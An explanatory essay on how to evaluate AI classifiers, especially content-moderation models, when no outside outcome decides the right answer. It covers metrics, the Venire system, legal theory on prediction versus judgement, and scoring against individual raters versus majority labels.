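# Evaluating AI in judgement tasks that have no external ground truth

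## Tasks with and without an outcome to check against

A classifier is a computer model that sorts items into categories, such as loan applications into likely and unlikely defaults, or online comments into acceptable and abusive. Developers evaluate a classifier by comparing its outputs with a set of answers they treat as correct, called the ground truth. They can get some of these answers by observing what happens, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. Other answers can only come from people's judgement. For example, the moderators of a discussion forum decide whether a comment is too rude to stay up, and no later event will show whether they decided correctly.

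The answer to an outcome task is an event or state of the world that somebody can observe, at least later or for some cases. In a judgement task, some person or group decides the answer, and there is no outside event to check it against. Much of content moderation, which means deciding which posts an online platform or community keeps up, is a judgement task, and AI now does a good deal of it. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said AI did half of its content review.

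### How developers train and test a classifier

Developers build classifiers for both kinds of task in the same way, so the difference is easy to overlook. They start with labelled items. The label records what happened in an outcome task, while in a judgement task it comes from a rater, meaning anyone who labels items for training or evaluation. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs are close to the labels. The trained model gives each new item a score between 0 and 1, which people usually read as the probability that the item is positive (such as malignant or abusive).

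Before anyone can act on a score, somebody has to choose a threshold at or above which action follows. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to perform advanced surgery at 10% or above. Whoever adopts that threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. So even in a task with an outcome to check against, people's values affect what they would do at a given risk, although the laboratory still determines whether the tumour was malignant.

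Developers test the model on labelled items held back from training. *Dataset splitting*, a University of Cambridge teaching page, gives an example with 1,000 items, 900 for training and 100 for testing. Method A gets 68% of the test items right, and the developer's own method B gets 64%. The developer may be tempted to change one of B's settings and run the test again. After enough attempts, B may beat A only because its settings happen to suit those 100 items, so ideally developers use the test set once and tune on a separate validation set.

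Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) followed this routine for a judgement task in *Venire*. Venire is a system that forecasts when the volunteer moderators of a Reddit community would disagree. For one experiment, the researchers took 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, each rated for toxicity by five people, and used 75% for training, 10% for validation and 15% for testing.

### Four measures

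Accuracy is the share of test items on which the classifier's decision matches the label. Koshy and colleagues' model achieved roughly 87% accuracy against the majority label, the most common answer among a comment's raters. That figure should be compared with a baseline of 79%, which a program would have scored by always answering "not toxic", because only 21% of the comments had "toxic" as their majority label.

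ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX scored 0.91, so if we pick one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour at random, the model assigns the higher risk to the first 91% of the time. ROC AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the ROC AUC unchanged, although no patient would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

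Calibration is the match between a model's probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 heart-surgery patients a 10% risk of death, about ten of them will die, to adapt an example from *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*. Judgement tasks have no such outcome to count, so researchers may instead use the share of people who chose a label. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) applied this check to a model's toxicity scores on 142,658 comments. Where the score was 0.97, the human average was only 0.49, even though the model had a respectable ROC AUC of 0.79 against the majority label. Using the share of people also makes it unclear what the probability refers to, a problem that doesn't arise with surgical deaths. If 60% of a large population would call a comment toxic, the right score is 0.6 for predicting one random person's answer and close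 to 1 for predicting the majority's.

Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, compares two sets of labels with each other and allows for matches that would occur by luck. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so random labelling at those rates would produce agreement of 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55, or 52%. Then

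kappa = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. (This is Cohen's version. Two others define chance differently and give 0.70 and 0.68 here.)

Some developers reject agreement measures such as kappa for judgement tasks. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier for Polish text, omits them on the ground that they assume a single correct label. That objection seems too strong, because the assumption isn't needed to compute kappa, only to treat a low value as proof of bad labelling.

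### The path of one reported comment

Rule 2 of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people post opinions for others to challenge, bans rudeness and hostility towards other users. A moderator in the study by Koshy and colleagues hesitated over the kind of comment that calls another user a Marxist. The moderator remarked that some people would not mind the description, while others would take it as an insult.

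A Reddit comment enters the moderation queue when a reader reports it or when AutoModerator, a tool that matches text against patterns set by the community, flags it. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) studied this queue through a survey of 110 Reddit moderators. A reader's report is one person's accusation, and nobody treats it as ground truth. If nobody flags a comment or comes across it while browsing, it stays up and no moderator labels it.

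If the community uses a classifier, the comment now gets a score. The score is a forecast based on earlier human labels, which may come from paid raters or from the community's own past decisions. Koshy and colleagues trained the final version of Venire on 3,369 decisions from r/ChangeMyView's log. Venire displays a separate forecast for each moderator and recommends a panel vote when it predicts that neither side will reach 70% of the team. On a large platform, the score may trigger action directly. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech and a separate system that determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers.

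A moderator reads the comment and approves or removes it, and that decision takes effect. Most of the moderators Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed regularly leave the queue before deciding, to look at the surrounding conversation, the user's history or earlier moderation. The decision creates the label, which is logged and may become training data for the next model. Meta's technology likewise learns from its reviewers' decisions. The log usually holds one label per comment, so it records what one moderator did, and the rest of the team may never learn of the case. Moderators also choose which cases to take from the queue, so one person's logged decisions are not a random sample of what that person would decide.

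The author of a removed comment can appeal. Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users file complaints against removals and account suspensions. Whoever reviews the complaint upholds or reverses the decision, which creates a second label that takes precedence over the first. The second reviewer may have more context, time or authority, but there is still no outcome comparable to a loan default or a biopsy result to check either label against.

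It is not always clear whether a person reviews an appeal. Meta's policy page *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, assigns the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts to people. Four months later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban was often through more AI. Where that happens, a case can be decided without any human label, and a company that trained its model on such cases would be training the model to repeat its own decisions.

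### Four cases

Tasks differ in what fixes the answer and in how much of it anyone gets to see.

| What fixes the answer | Example | Where the label comes from | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome that is always seen | Default, among loans granted | The repayment record | Nothing within this group; applicants whom the lender refused have no outcome |
| An outcome seen late or for some cases only | Re-arrest after release; cancer confirmed by biopsy | Police records; the laboratory | What detained people would have done; the state of tumours that nobody sampled |
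| A written policy that supposedly fixes it | Whether a post breaks a platform's rules | A rater or moderator applying the policy | Whether that reading of the policy was the right one, if there is a right one |
| Preference alone | Which of two jokes is funnier | Whoever gives an opinion | Only the opinions of people whom nobody asked |

The first two rows are outcome tasks. Their records can have serious gaps, but a correct answer exists even when nobody has recorded it. A tumour that was never sampled is still either malignant or benign, so experts who disagree about it cannot all be right. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) place medical imaging, fraud detection and forecasting in this group because surgery, investigations and events eventually supply the answer for at least some items. They put jokes at the other extreme, where two people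 can laugh at different jokes without either making an error.

### Why moderation falls between policy and preference

Platforms generally talk about moderation as though it belonged in the third row. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta's statement to the *Guardian* in November 2026 that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans. That claim assumes there is a correct decision, which someone has to supply. Before deployment, Meta compares its models with its most experienced reviewers, so the benchmark is those reviewers' reading of the written policy.

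This is reasonable for part of the work. A moderator who overlooks a slur in a long comment has made a mistake, and will normally admit it when a colleague points to the word. Some policies also depend on outside facts rather than anyone's taste. Meta gives the example of a misleading headline about public health and a nearly identical one that is accurate because two words were changed.

Other rules leave more to judgement. The guidelines for Rule 2 on r/ChangeMyView are detailed, but moderators must still judge whether a comment contains "excessive passive-aggression". *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports similar room for disagreement when two annotators independently applied finalised guidelines to posts from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in a subset of safe posts, but disagreed on 31 posts in a random subset, 163 in a subset of moderated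 posts and 120 in a subset of nearly moderated posts. Most of the disputes concerned rude, intolerant or threatening content.

The annotators resolved 21 of the 31 disagreements through discussion. They refined the guidelines as they went, so they were partly writing the rule they were supposed to be applying. A third annotator decided the other ten. That is a sensible way to finish a dataset, but it doesn't check the labels against independent evidence, as a biopsy can check a diagnosis.

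Resnick and colleagues accept that a reasonable analyst could see a policy as either fixing the right answer or only guiding judgement, and they build a formal model of utility for each view. Suppose 90% of the relevant population would call one post a violation, and 60% would say the same of another. If the policy fixes the answer, both posts may simply be violations, with the 60% post harder to recognise. If the policy only guides judgement, the 90% post is more of a violation than the 60% post. Koshy and colleagues fully adopt the view that judgement decides. They call their task purely subjective and consider a model correct only to the extent that it anticipates the preferences of those who decide.

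The two views also differ on how to treat a single label made from several annotators' answers. *Bielik Guard* counts a text as belonging to a category if at least 60% of annotators put it there. A text that 55% of them call hateful is therefore labelled not hateful in the test, though a simple majority rule would label it hateful. On the policy view, one of those labels is wrong, while on the other view the cut-off is a convention and the informative figure is the share of annotators who chose the category.

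### Why "subjective" does not mean "random"

Subjective ground truth consists of people's judgements, which may differ without anyone being mistaken. It would be a poor target for a model if those judgements were arbitrary. One way to check is to show the same person the same item twice. Vanbelle and colleagues distinguish such studies from those that compare different people. Someone answering at random will often contradict their earlier answer, whereas someone with a firm but unusual standard will give the same answer again and still disagree with everyone else. Resnick and colleagues mention liberal and conservative raters who consistently apply different standards when judging the tone of political content.

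A prediction of how a rater will answer can also be checked against the answer that rater gave. The Venire model makes such predictions from a comment and the rater's identity. On the toxicity data, it matched 82% of individual ratings, with a ROC AUC of 0.88 (random guessing would score about 0.5). On a smaller set, in which paid raters applied Rule 2 to real r/ChangeMyView comments, it matched 73%, with a ROC AUC of 0.82.

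Much of that success may come from the comments themselves, since some are plainly vile and others plainly harmless. The evidence that individual raters have stable standards of their own is mixed. Koshy and colleagues also asked the model to pick out the comments on which raters would split closely. With the toxicity data, telling it which five people had rated a comment raised its ROC AUC from 0.69 to 0.74. With the Rule 2 data, the same information didn't help (0.62 against 0.63), though 200 test comments are few for detecting a gain like the one on the toxicity data.

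Real labels also contain some randomness. Raters get tired, misread instructions or click the wrong button. Resnick and colleagues use the term label noise only for this mismatch between the answer a person gives and what that person thinks. Raters can also disagree because they lack facts. Meta's *How review teams work* notes that bullying often depends on the relationship between the people involved, which a reviewer may not know. A log with one label per comment doesn't show whether a removal came from a slip, a gap in the reviewer's knowledge or a strict moderator's considered judgement.

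## What it can mean for a model to be correct when no outside fact decides

A model trained on past decisions can forecast what moderators would do with a new comment. In discussing what researchers should study before communities rely on Venire, Koshy and colleagues worry that moderators may defer to the model instead of judging for themselves. They consider the task purely subjective, and the model sees the same information as the moderator. They infer that a rational moderator should use a forecast only as a signal of how colleagues will act, and should keep it out of their own judgement.

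The inference needs a couple of steps that the paper leaves unstated. In full, it might run like this:

1. No outside fact makes a moderation decision right or wrong. A forecast is correct if it matches what the person in question would choose.
2. The model has no information about the comment that the moderator lacks.
3. A moderator ought to decide according to their own preference, and knows that preference at least as well as the model does.
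4. A moderator knows colleagues' preferences less well than the model does.
5. So a forecast can teach a moderator something about colleagues, but nothing about how to decide the case.

In an outcome task, such as estimating the risk that a tumour is malignant, a surgeon who sees a 40% estimate from ADNEX learns something about the tumour. When Venire predicts that seven of ten colleagues would remove a comment, the moderator learns something about those colleagues, and on this argument there is nothing further to learn about the comment.

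Koshy and colleagues suggest this conclusion and call for a formal model to test it. The conclusion is good advice in many cases, but premises 1, 2 and 3 are all weaker than they look.

### Moderators who disagree with themselves

Premise 3 assumes that a moderator has a settled preference to consult. Suppose a moderator has approved nine of the last ten comments that called somebody a Marxist, and is about to remove the next one at the end of a long evening. Venire might well forecast that this moderator would approve it. That forecast looks useful, especially as psychologists have found that a model of a judge's past judgements can be more accurate than the judge.

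The best reply is that those psychologists had outcomes to check against. Without an outcome, a decision closer to the moderator's average is not necessarily closer to the truth. The new comment may be nastier in some way the model did not detect, or the moderator may have changed their mind about the word. A model trained on old decisions would treat that change as a mistake.

This reply shows that the moderator need not defer to the forecast, but not that they should ignore it. A surprising forecast is a reason to reread the comment and look for anything that sets it apart from the earlier nine. If the moderator finds nothing, two users are about to get different treatment for the same behaviour, which is a problem whichever treatment was right.

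In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) define noise as unwanted variability in judgements that ought to be identical. Unlike bias, which is the average error, noise can be measured without knowing the true value. Similarly, someone looking at the back of a shooting target can see how widely the shots are scattered without seeing the bullseye. Noise can therefore be measured even in what they call evaluative judgements, such as criminal sentences, where no later event reveals the right answer.

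A small invented example shows the calculation. Two moderators rate the rudeness of two comments from 0 to 10. Moderator A gives them 8 and 4, while B gives both of them 4. The variance between the moderators is 4 on the first comment and 0 on the second, so the average is 2. Kahneman and colleagues call this system noise (squared) and divide it into two parts:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise², here 2 = 1 + 1.

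Level noise arises because A is two points harsher on average, and pattern noise arises because A is especially harsh about one comment. Some pattern noise reflects a stable difference in outlook and some reflects the occasion, such as A's mood that evening. To separate the two, we would have to ask A to rate the same comments again.

If each comment has one right answer, inconsistency also implies error, because when two moderators contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Koshy and colleagues cite a study by Lucas, Alm and Bailey in which moderators disagreed on 23% of 222 doubly labelled comments. Under that assumption, at least 11.5% of all the individual decisions were mistakes, whatever the right answers were. If judgement alone decides what is right, there may have been no mistakes, but the outcome for about one comment in four would still have depended on which of the two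 moderators handled it.

Decisions with little noise can still be bad. A moderator who removes every comment containing the word "Marxist", for example, is perfectly consistent. Some variability is also useful. Koshy and colleagues see clear benefits in a team with diverse perspectives, and think the problem comes from letting one member decide each case. On that view, a team should welcome differences of opinion among its members but try to make its decisions more consistent by having a panel vote on each case.

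### Colleagues as evidence about the rule

Some moderators see themselves as applying the team's policy rather than expressing a preference, and they may apply it in ways they personally dislike. For them, a colleague's opinion is evidence about what the policy requires, much as a second doctor's opinion is evidence about a diagnosis.

How strong is the evidence? Suppose every moderator reads Rule 2 correctly 70% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and neither answer is likelier at the outset. One moderator leans towards approving a comment, and then finds that two colleagues have voted to remove it. The odds in favour of removal are

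(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.3/0.7) = 2.3,

or a probability of 70%. The moderator should switch.

The case for removal weakens if the moderator has forecasts of the colleagues' votes instead of the votes themselves. Venire's model matched 73% of individual ratings on the Rule 2 data. If its errors are independent of whether the colleague would have been right, each forecast points to the right answer with a probability of 0.73 × 0.7 + 0.27 × 0.3, or 59%. The odds that removal is right fall to (0.59/0.41)² × (0.3/0.7), about 0.9, which is a probability of 47%, so the moderator should narrowly stay with their first view. In practice the forecasts deserve even less weight, since they come from one model and will tend to be wrong together.

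So premise 3 fails for a moderator who is trying to apply a policy, though a forecast of colleagues' opinions is weaker evidence than the opinions themselves. Newcomers have more to gain from these forecasts. Several moderators who tried Venire on a community they didn't run said in interviews that they found the forecasts helpful for learning its norms, and one described the model as "a distilled version of past moderation decisions". Another said they would probably go with a confident forecast when they were unsure.

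A good reply on behalf of Koshy and colleagues concerns votes rather than beliefs. A panel is useful because each member contributes a separate judgement. If all three members adjust their votes towards the same forecast, the panel has in effect counted the model's forecast three times. Koshy and colleagues call this an AI information cascade, and designed the interface so that nobody sees the direction of earlier votes before casting their own. A moderator can therefore accept that a forecast is evidence and still set it aside until after the vote. One participant wanted a discussion after the vote, so that a member who felt strongly and had lost could argue the case.

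### Comments that turn on a fact

Premise 2 holds for the text on the screen but not for the knowledge a reader brings to it. *Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2024) borrows an example from other researchers, in which a moderator has to decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead" is derogatory. An American might take the word as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, while a Dutch reader might recall its use as a slur in the Second World War. A moderator who knows only one meaning could learn the other from a model that has picked up both, and would then have learned a fact about the word. A model could also help a moderator who doesn't realise that a sentence is a quotation.

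Koshy and colleagues could answer that in these cases a moderator needs the missing fact rather than a forecast of how the team would decide. If Venire predicts that most of the team would remove the "Cheesehead" comment, a puzzled moderator can't tell whether the others know something or are just stricter. A note on the word's history would settle that. Once everybody has the facts, any remaining disagreement is the kind that premise 1 describes.

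That seems right, but somebody has to separate the facts from the evaluation, and a single forecast merges them. A surprising forecast can at least prompt a search for something the moderator missed, which is another way it can properly influence their decision, contrary to the conclusion.

### A forecast of one's own decision

Suppose Venire forecasts that a particular moderator will remove a comment, and the moderator sees this before deciding. They can make the forecast true by removing the comment or false by approving it, but they still need a reason to choose. If "correct" only means "what the moderator will choose", the answer can't help the moderator decide, though other people could use it.

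This objection supports the practical conclusion that moderators should not take their decisions from a forecast, but it challenges premise 1. Legal theorists argued over the same point long before anyone built a classifier. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes addressed people who study law in order to appear before judges or advise others on how to keep out of court. Their clients want to know when they risk coming up against the power of the state. Holmes therefore adopted the standpoint of a "bad man", who cares nothing for legal principles but wants to know how the courts of Massachusetts are likely to act. He defined "the law" as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact".

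The definition suits a client or a lawyer, but a judge who adopted it would have to decide a case by predicting their own ruling. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this point in *The Concept of Law* (1961). In the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, he allowed that a private person's statement of the law may be a prediction of what the courts will do, but argued that a court's own statement can't be. The court's statement is either a disguise for unlimited discretion or a statement of a rule that the court accepts as a standard for its decisions.

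Hart explained the difference through a game. At first the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. Later they appoint a scorer, whose rulings are final. Nobody can overturn a ruling, so in one sense "the score is what the scorer says it is". But the scorer is still supposed to apply the rule and can get it wrong, for example by recording a run when the batsman never moved, and the mistaken ruling still counts. A player who protests is applying the same rule without official standing, not wrongly predicting what the scorer would say.

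Hart then imagined a different game, "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In that game, a player's statement about the score could only be a prediction of the scorer's ruling, and asking whether the scorer had got it right would be meaningless.

Premise 1 treats moderation as scorer's discretion. For some communities that is a fair description. Koshy and colleagues mention earlier research in which somebody told a new moderator to "do whatever you feel" would improve the community. But Rule 2 of r/ChangeMyView comes with detailed guidelines, and a moderator who removed a friendly comment because they disliked its author would be misapplying it. Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, describes an example from Hart's critic Ronald Dworkin. A lieutenant may order a sergeant to take the five most experienced men on patrol, or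 to pick any five. Both orders leave the sergeant some choice, but the sergeant can pick the wrong men only under the first, which Rule 2 resembles.

The comparison is limited because a superior set the sergeant's standard, whereas Shiner points out that an appeal court following its own earlier decisions takes its standards from equals. Volunteer moderators are mostly in the court's position, since they usually write their guidelines together and revise them after difficult cases.

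Hart thought that rules leave some cases unsettled. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates, and whoever wrote it may never have thought about electric toy cars. In such a case the official has to weigh the quiet of the park against the children's enjoyment, and Hart called the result "in effect a choice". That choice need not be arbitrary. Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* describes a 1956 paper in which Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a determinate rule, as a reasoned and constrained way of deciding.

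The comments that Venire would send to a panel are mostly borderline cases, like roller skates under a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart accepted that in such cases a guarded prediction of what the courts will do is often the most that anyone can usefully offer about the law. Forecasts therefore have a proper role when a moderator wonders how the team would vote, because the moderator is then in the position of Holmes's lawyer, who wants to predict a court's decision. When the same moderator casts a vote, they are in the judge's position and need reasons drawn from the comment and the rule.

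Koshy and colleagues could reply that premise 1 was meant to define success only for the model, not for moderators. On that reading the premise is true, since a forecast of someone's choice is correct when it matches the choice. But it no longer follows that the choice itself can't be mistaken. For example, a model can correctly forecast a moderator's careless removal even though the removal is a mistake.

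### One comment, five standards

Whether a model's forecast is correct can depend on the standard used, as an invented case shows. On r/ChangeMyView, one user tells another: "Typical Marxist. You'd rather feel righteous than read the study I linked." A model forecasts "remove". A reader reports the comment, and a moderator approves it. If all ten moderators had voted without discussion, six would have removed it. If they had discussed it first, someone would have pointed out that the other user proudly calls themself a Marxist, and the team would have voted seven to three to keep it. After a second report, the head moderator removes the comment and closes the matter. The forecast matches the vote without discussion and the final decision, but not the first moderator's decision or the vote after discussion.

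| Standard of correctness | Correct decision | Was "remove" correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of the moderator who took the case | Approve | No |
| The majority of the team | Remove, by 6 to 4 | Yes |
| The team's considered view after discussion | Approve, by 7 to 3 | No |
| The written policy | Unclear: the remark is rude, but the guidelines leave the degree to judgement | Perhaps |
| The final authority's ruling | Remove | Yes |

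The individual's choice is the right target for a model that forecasts votes. But it is almost useless as a standard for judging moderators, because whatever they choose counts as correct unless they clicked the wrong option by mistake.

Koshy and colleagues measure the quality of decisions by how often the outcome reflects the majority view among the raters. This measure is hard to reconcile with their advice to moderators. If a good decision is one that most of the team would support, a moderator who has to decide alone has a strong reason to follow a reliable forecast of the team's view. The advice makes sense when a panel votes, because the vote is meant to collect independent opinions, but it makes much less sense for the many cases that never go to a panel.

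A panel is also only a sample of the team. If a team of ten moderators splits six to four, one moderator chosen at random matches the majority 60% of the time, and the majority of a random panel of three matches it 67% of the time (80 of the 120 possible panels). So on a close case, even a panel will often reach the wrong answer by this standard.

The considered view has the best claim to being correct in this example, because only the discussion put the relevant fact in front of everybody. But in a discussion, people may give way to whoever argues longest. The larger problem is that teams discuss few comments, so almost no such labels exist. A developer will normally have to train on individual decisions and hope that they approximate what the team would have said after discussion.

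The written policy has an advantage over the other four because users can read it. In another chapter, *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, Hart rejected the idea that the rules of a game are "really" directions to the umpire and the scorer. Players follow them too. Most people who follow Rule 2 do so as they write, without a moderator, and they would have nothing to follow if the rule meant only "whatever the moderators will remove". But a policy can have gaps or contradict itself where it matters most. Huang describes a case in which Facebook removed a post over a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels. The company's rule banned "support or praise" for certain people and groups, but it gave no examples of either and didn't list whom it covered. Two aims conflicted in the case of the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which Facebook removed under its ban on child nudity and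 later restored for its historical importance.

The policy can also conflict with the final authority's decision. Facebook once removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot". The Oversight Board, a body of experts that reviews some of Meta's hard cases, found that the removal followed the company's community standards. The Board still overturned it because it conflicted with Facebook's stated values and with international human rights law. A model trained to apply the community standards would have predicted removal, which was correct under the rule but didn't match the Board's decision.

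A final ruling ends the dispute, but reversals on appeal may not be a good measure of the first moderator's errors. Justice Jackson explained why in *Brown v. Allen*, a 1953 United States Supreme Court case, when discussing federal courts that reopen convictions by state courts. He wrote that whenever one court reviews another it will reverse some decisions, because the people on each court have different outlooks, and that this doesn't prove the higher court has done better justice. The justices, he wrote, were "infallible only because we are final", and a "super-Supreme Court" would reverse a good many of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

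Hart would have objected to Justice Jackson's word "infallible", since a final ruling may still be plainly wrong under the rule. But both deny that the power to end an argument is evidence of being right. If fewer of a platform's decisions are reversed on appeal, the first decisions might have improved, but it might equally be that the appeal reviewers have come to share the first reviewers' outlook, or that the same model now does both jobs.

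### Accuracy and legitimacy

Huang argues that if standards diverge on hard cases, accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure there. According to Huang, researchers who test language models as moderators mostly assume there is an objective or generally accepted way to tell right decisions from errors. In practice, they judge the models against other people's decisions, and those people disagree. Judges disagree too. By Huang's count, the United States Supreme Court decided 43 free-speech cases in the two decades to June 2024, with dissents in 26 and a five-to-four vote in seven. Huang also thinks perfect accuracy is undesirable, because it would require a single standard for everyone on a global platform and leave no room to contest that standard's values.

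Huang would instead judge a moderation system by its legitimacy, meaning whether the platform can justify its power over users' speech and whether people accept it. In easy cases, where the post clearly does or doesn't break a rule, decisions should be correct, fast and transparent. Cases are hard when the facts are complicated, the rule is vague, several rules conflict, or following a rule's wording would defeat its purpose. In these cases, the platform should give good reasons and let users take part, for example by commenting or appealing.

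*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) also distinguishes easy cases from hard ones. It calls for speed and automation in the easy cases, and for language models to give human experts reasons in the hard ones. It notes that the models may be inconsistent in their final verdicts but are good at picking out the problematic part of a text.

But legitimacy also depends on some measure of error, as does sorting cases into easy and hard. Huang suggests treating a case as hard when the model is uncertain or disagrees with a human moderator. A model that is confidently wrong about Dutch slang would treat the "Cheesehead" comment as easy, and nobody would notice unless they checked a sample of the easy cases against a better-informed judgement. Assessing fairness also requires a measure of error. Huang rightly says that 99.99% accuracy would be worrying if the remaining errors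 fell mostly on minorities, but we must decide which decisions were errors before we can find out whom they affect.

Huang reports evidence that users find language models' explanations convincing, and that a model may explain a case well once a human has supplied the verdict, even when it couldn't have understood the case unaided. Huang counts this as a strength because it saves experts' time, but it is also a danger. If a model can write equally persuasive explanations for removing a comment and for keeping it, the explanation gives the user no evidence that the decision was sound. An appeal has a similar weakness if the reviewer has no standard for judging the first decision wrong.

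Huang can fairly answer that the proposal keeps accuracy as the standard for easy cases, which are the great majority, and applies it to both single decisions and the whole system. Huang also denies that every explanation is a justification. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the article's subtitle, "From Accuracy to Legitimacy", suggests. It concerns what can count as an error in a hard case.

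Reviewers can find many errors in a content moderation decision even when nobody can say which verdict is right. They may disagree about whether calling someone a typical Marxist is too rude to stay up, but they can still check whether the explanation cites a rule that doesn't exist, misquotes the comment or ignores what the user said in the appeal. They can also check whether the platform removed one post and kept a nearly identical one on the same day.

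## How to score a model against people who disagree

Suppose a developer has many people's labels for each comment in a test set and wants to give a model a single score. One method counts how often the model matches the majority label. Another counts how often the model matches each person's label, which gives an agreement score. The two methods can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders.

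Take ten comments. On six of them, 55% of a large pool of raters would vote for removal, and on the other four, 95% would. Model A removes only the six, and Model B removes only the four. All ten comments have a majority for removal, so A matches the majority label on six comments and B on four. Against individual raters, a model earns on each comment the share of people who agree with it:

A: (6 × 0.55 + 4 × 0.05) / 10 = 35%

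B: (6 × 0.45 + 4 × 0.95) / 10 = 65%

| | Score against a large panel's majority | Score against individual raters |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 35% |
| Model B | 40% | 65% |
| A model that matches every majority | 100% | 71% |

Model A leaves up four comments that almost everyone wants removed, while model B leaves up six that divide people nearly in half. Majority labels don't capture this difference, because a comment gets the same label whether 55% or 95% of people want it removed.

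### Why majority labels distort the score

Resnick and colleagues give a formal argument for scoring against one rater at a time. They define an item's rater response state as the distribution of labels that the relevant population would give it. With only two labels, a single number describes this distribution, such as 0.55 if 55% of the population would choose "remove". They treat each rater's label as an independent random draw from the distribution.

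They then define two kinds of utility, meaning the value of having the classifier. In the subjective utility model, utility is the classifier's expected score against a randomly chosen person. For a score that we can work out item by item, this is

subjective utility = average over items i of Σ score(c(xᵢ), l) × sᵢ(l),

where c(xᵢ) is the classifier's output for item i, sᵢ(l) is the share of people who would give it label l, and the sum runs over the possible labels. In the objective utility model, each item also has a correct label gᵢ, which may be hidden, and only that label matters:

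objective utility = average over items i of score(c(xᵢ), gᵢ).

One randomly chosen rater per item is enough for an unbiased estimate of subjective utility. The chance that this rater gives item i the label l is sᵢ(l), so the expected score on that item equals the sum in the formula. This holds for every item, so it also holds for the average. If more raters are available, the developer should score the model against each of them and average the scores, which keeps the expected value the same and reduces random variation.

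A majority vote doesn't have this property, because it exaggerates the more common opinion, and adding raters increases the exaggeration. Suppose 60% of people would remove every comment in a set, and a classifier always answers "remove". Its subjective utility is 0.6. Scored against the majority vote of a panel of three, its expected score is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.65. With a panel of five it is 0.68, and with a very large panel it is nearly 1.

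The exaggeration can also reverse a ranking. In an example from Resnick and colleagues, 90% of raters label 35% of the items positive, and 30% of raters label the rest positive. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a utility of 0.51, and one that always answers "negative" has 0.49. Against panels of three, they score 0.48 and 0.52. But in the ten-comment example, B would still score far above A against a panel of five, and the order reverses only when the panel has about 90 members. Few developers can afford a panel that large, so how much an ordinary panel distorts the scores depends on the data.

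The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of subjective utility, which values a classifier by its average agreement with individuals. The substantive disagreement is about when to accept that definition.

### Is there a right answer, and are all mistakes equally bad?

Resnick and colleagues base the choice of scoring method on two properties of the task. Objectivity means that each item has a correct answer regardless of what raters think. Equanimity means that a mistake does the same harm whether the item was obvious or borderline.

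A missed tumour illustrates equanimity. The harm to the patient is the same whether 60% or 90% of radiologists would have spotted it. But the hospital may face greater legal liability if 90% would have.

| Is there an objective answer? | Are all mistakes equally harmful? | Recommended method |
|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Score against individual raters and average |
| Yes | No | The same, as a practical compromise |
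| Yes | Yes | Score against the true answers; without them, no method has a theoretical justification |

Scoring against individuals weights each mistake by how far the majority outnumbers the minority. On a 55% comment, the better decision agrees with 55% of people and the worse one with 45%, a difference of 10 points. On a 95% comment, the difference is 90 points. A 95% comment therefore counts nine times as much as a 55% comment, which is why B's four good decisions outweigh A's six.

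That weighting seems reasonable for ordinary rudeness, but it is harder to defend if a written policy fixes the answer and the harm comes from the post itself. A threat in coded language that only 55% of raters recognise may be more dangerous than an obvious insult, because most readers won't report it. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas could give extra weight to clear cases, and recommend theirs partly because it can be measured from individual labels alone. But if harm rises as agreement falls, weighting by agreement is wrong even as an approximation.

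Majority scoring is also right for some communities. Suppose a team of ten moderators has decided that a correct decision is one that most of the team would make, and that every departure from the majority is equally bad. The majority view is then the ground truth, and the team can find it by asking all ten members. Koshy and colleagues' measure of decision quality fits this description. For that team, A is better than B. If the team finds this absurd, it doesn't actually think all departures from the majority are equally bad.

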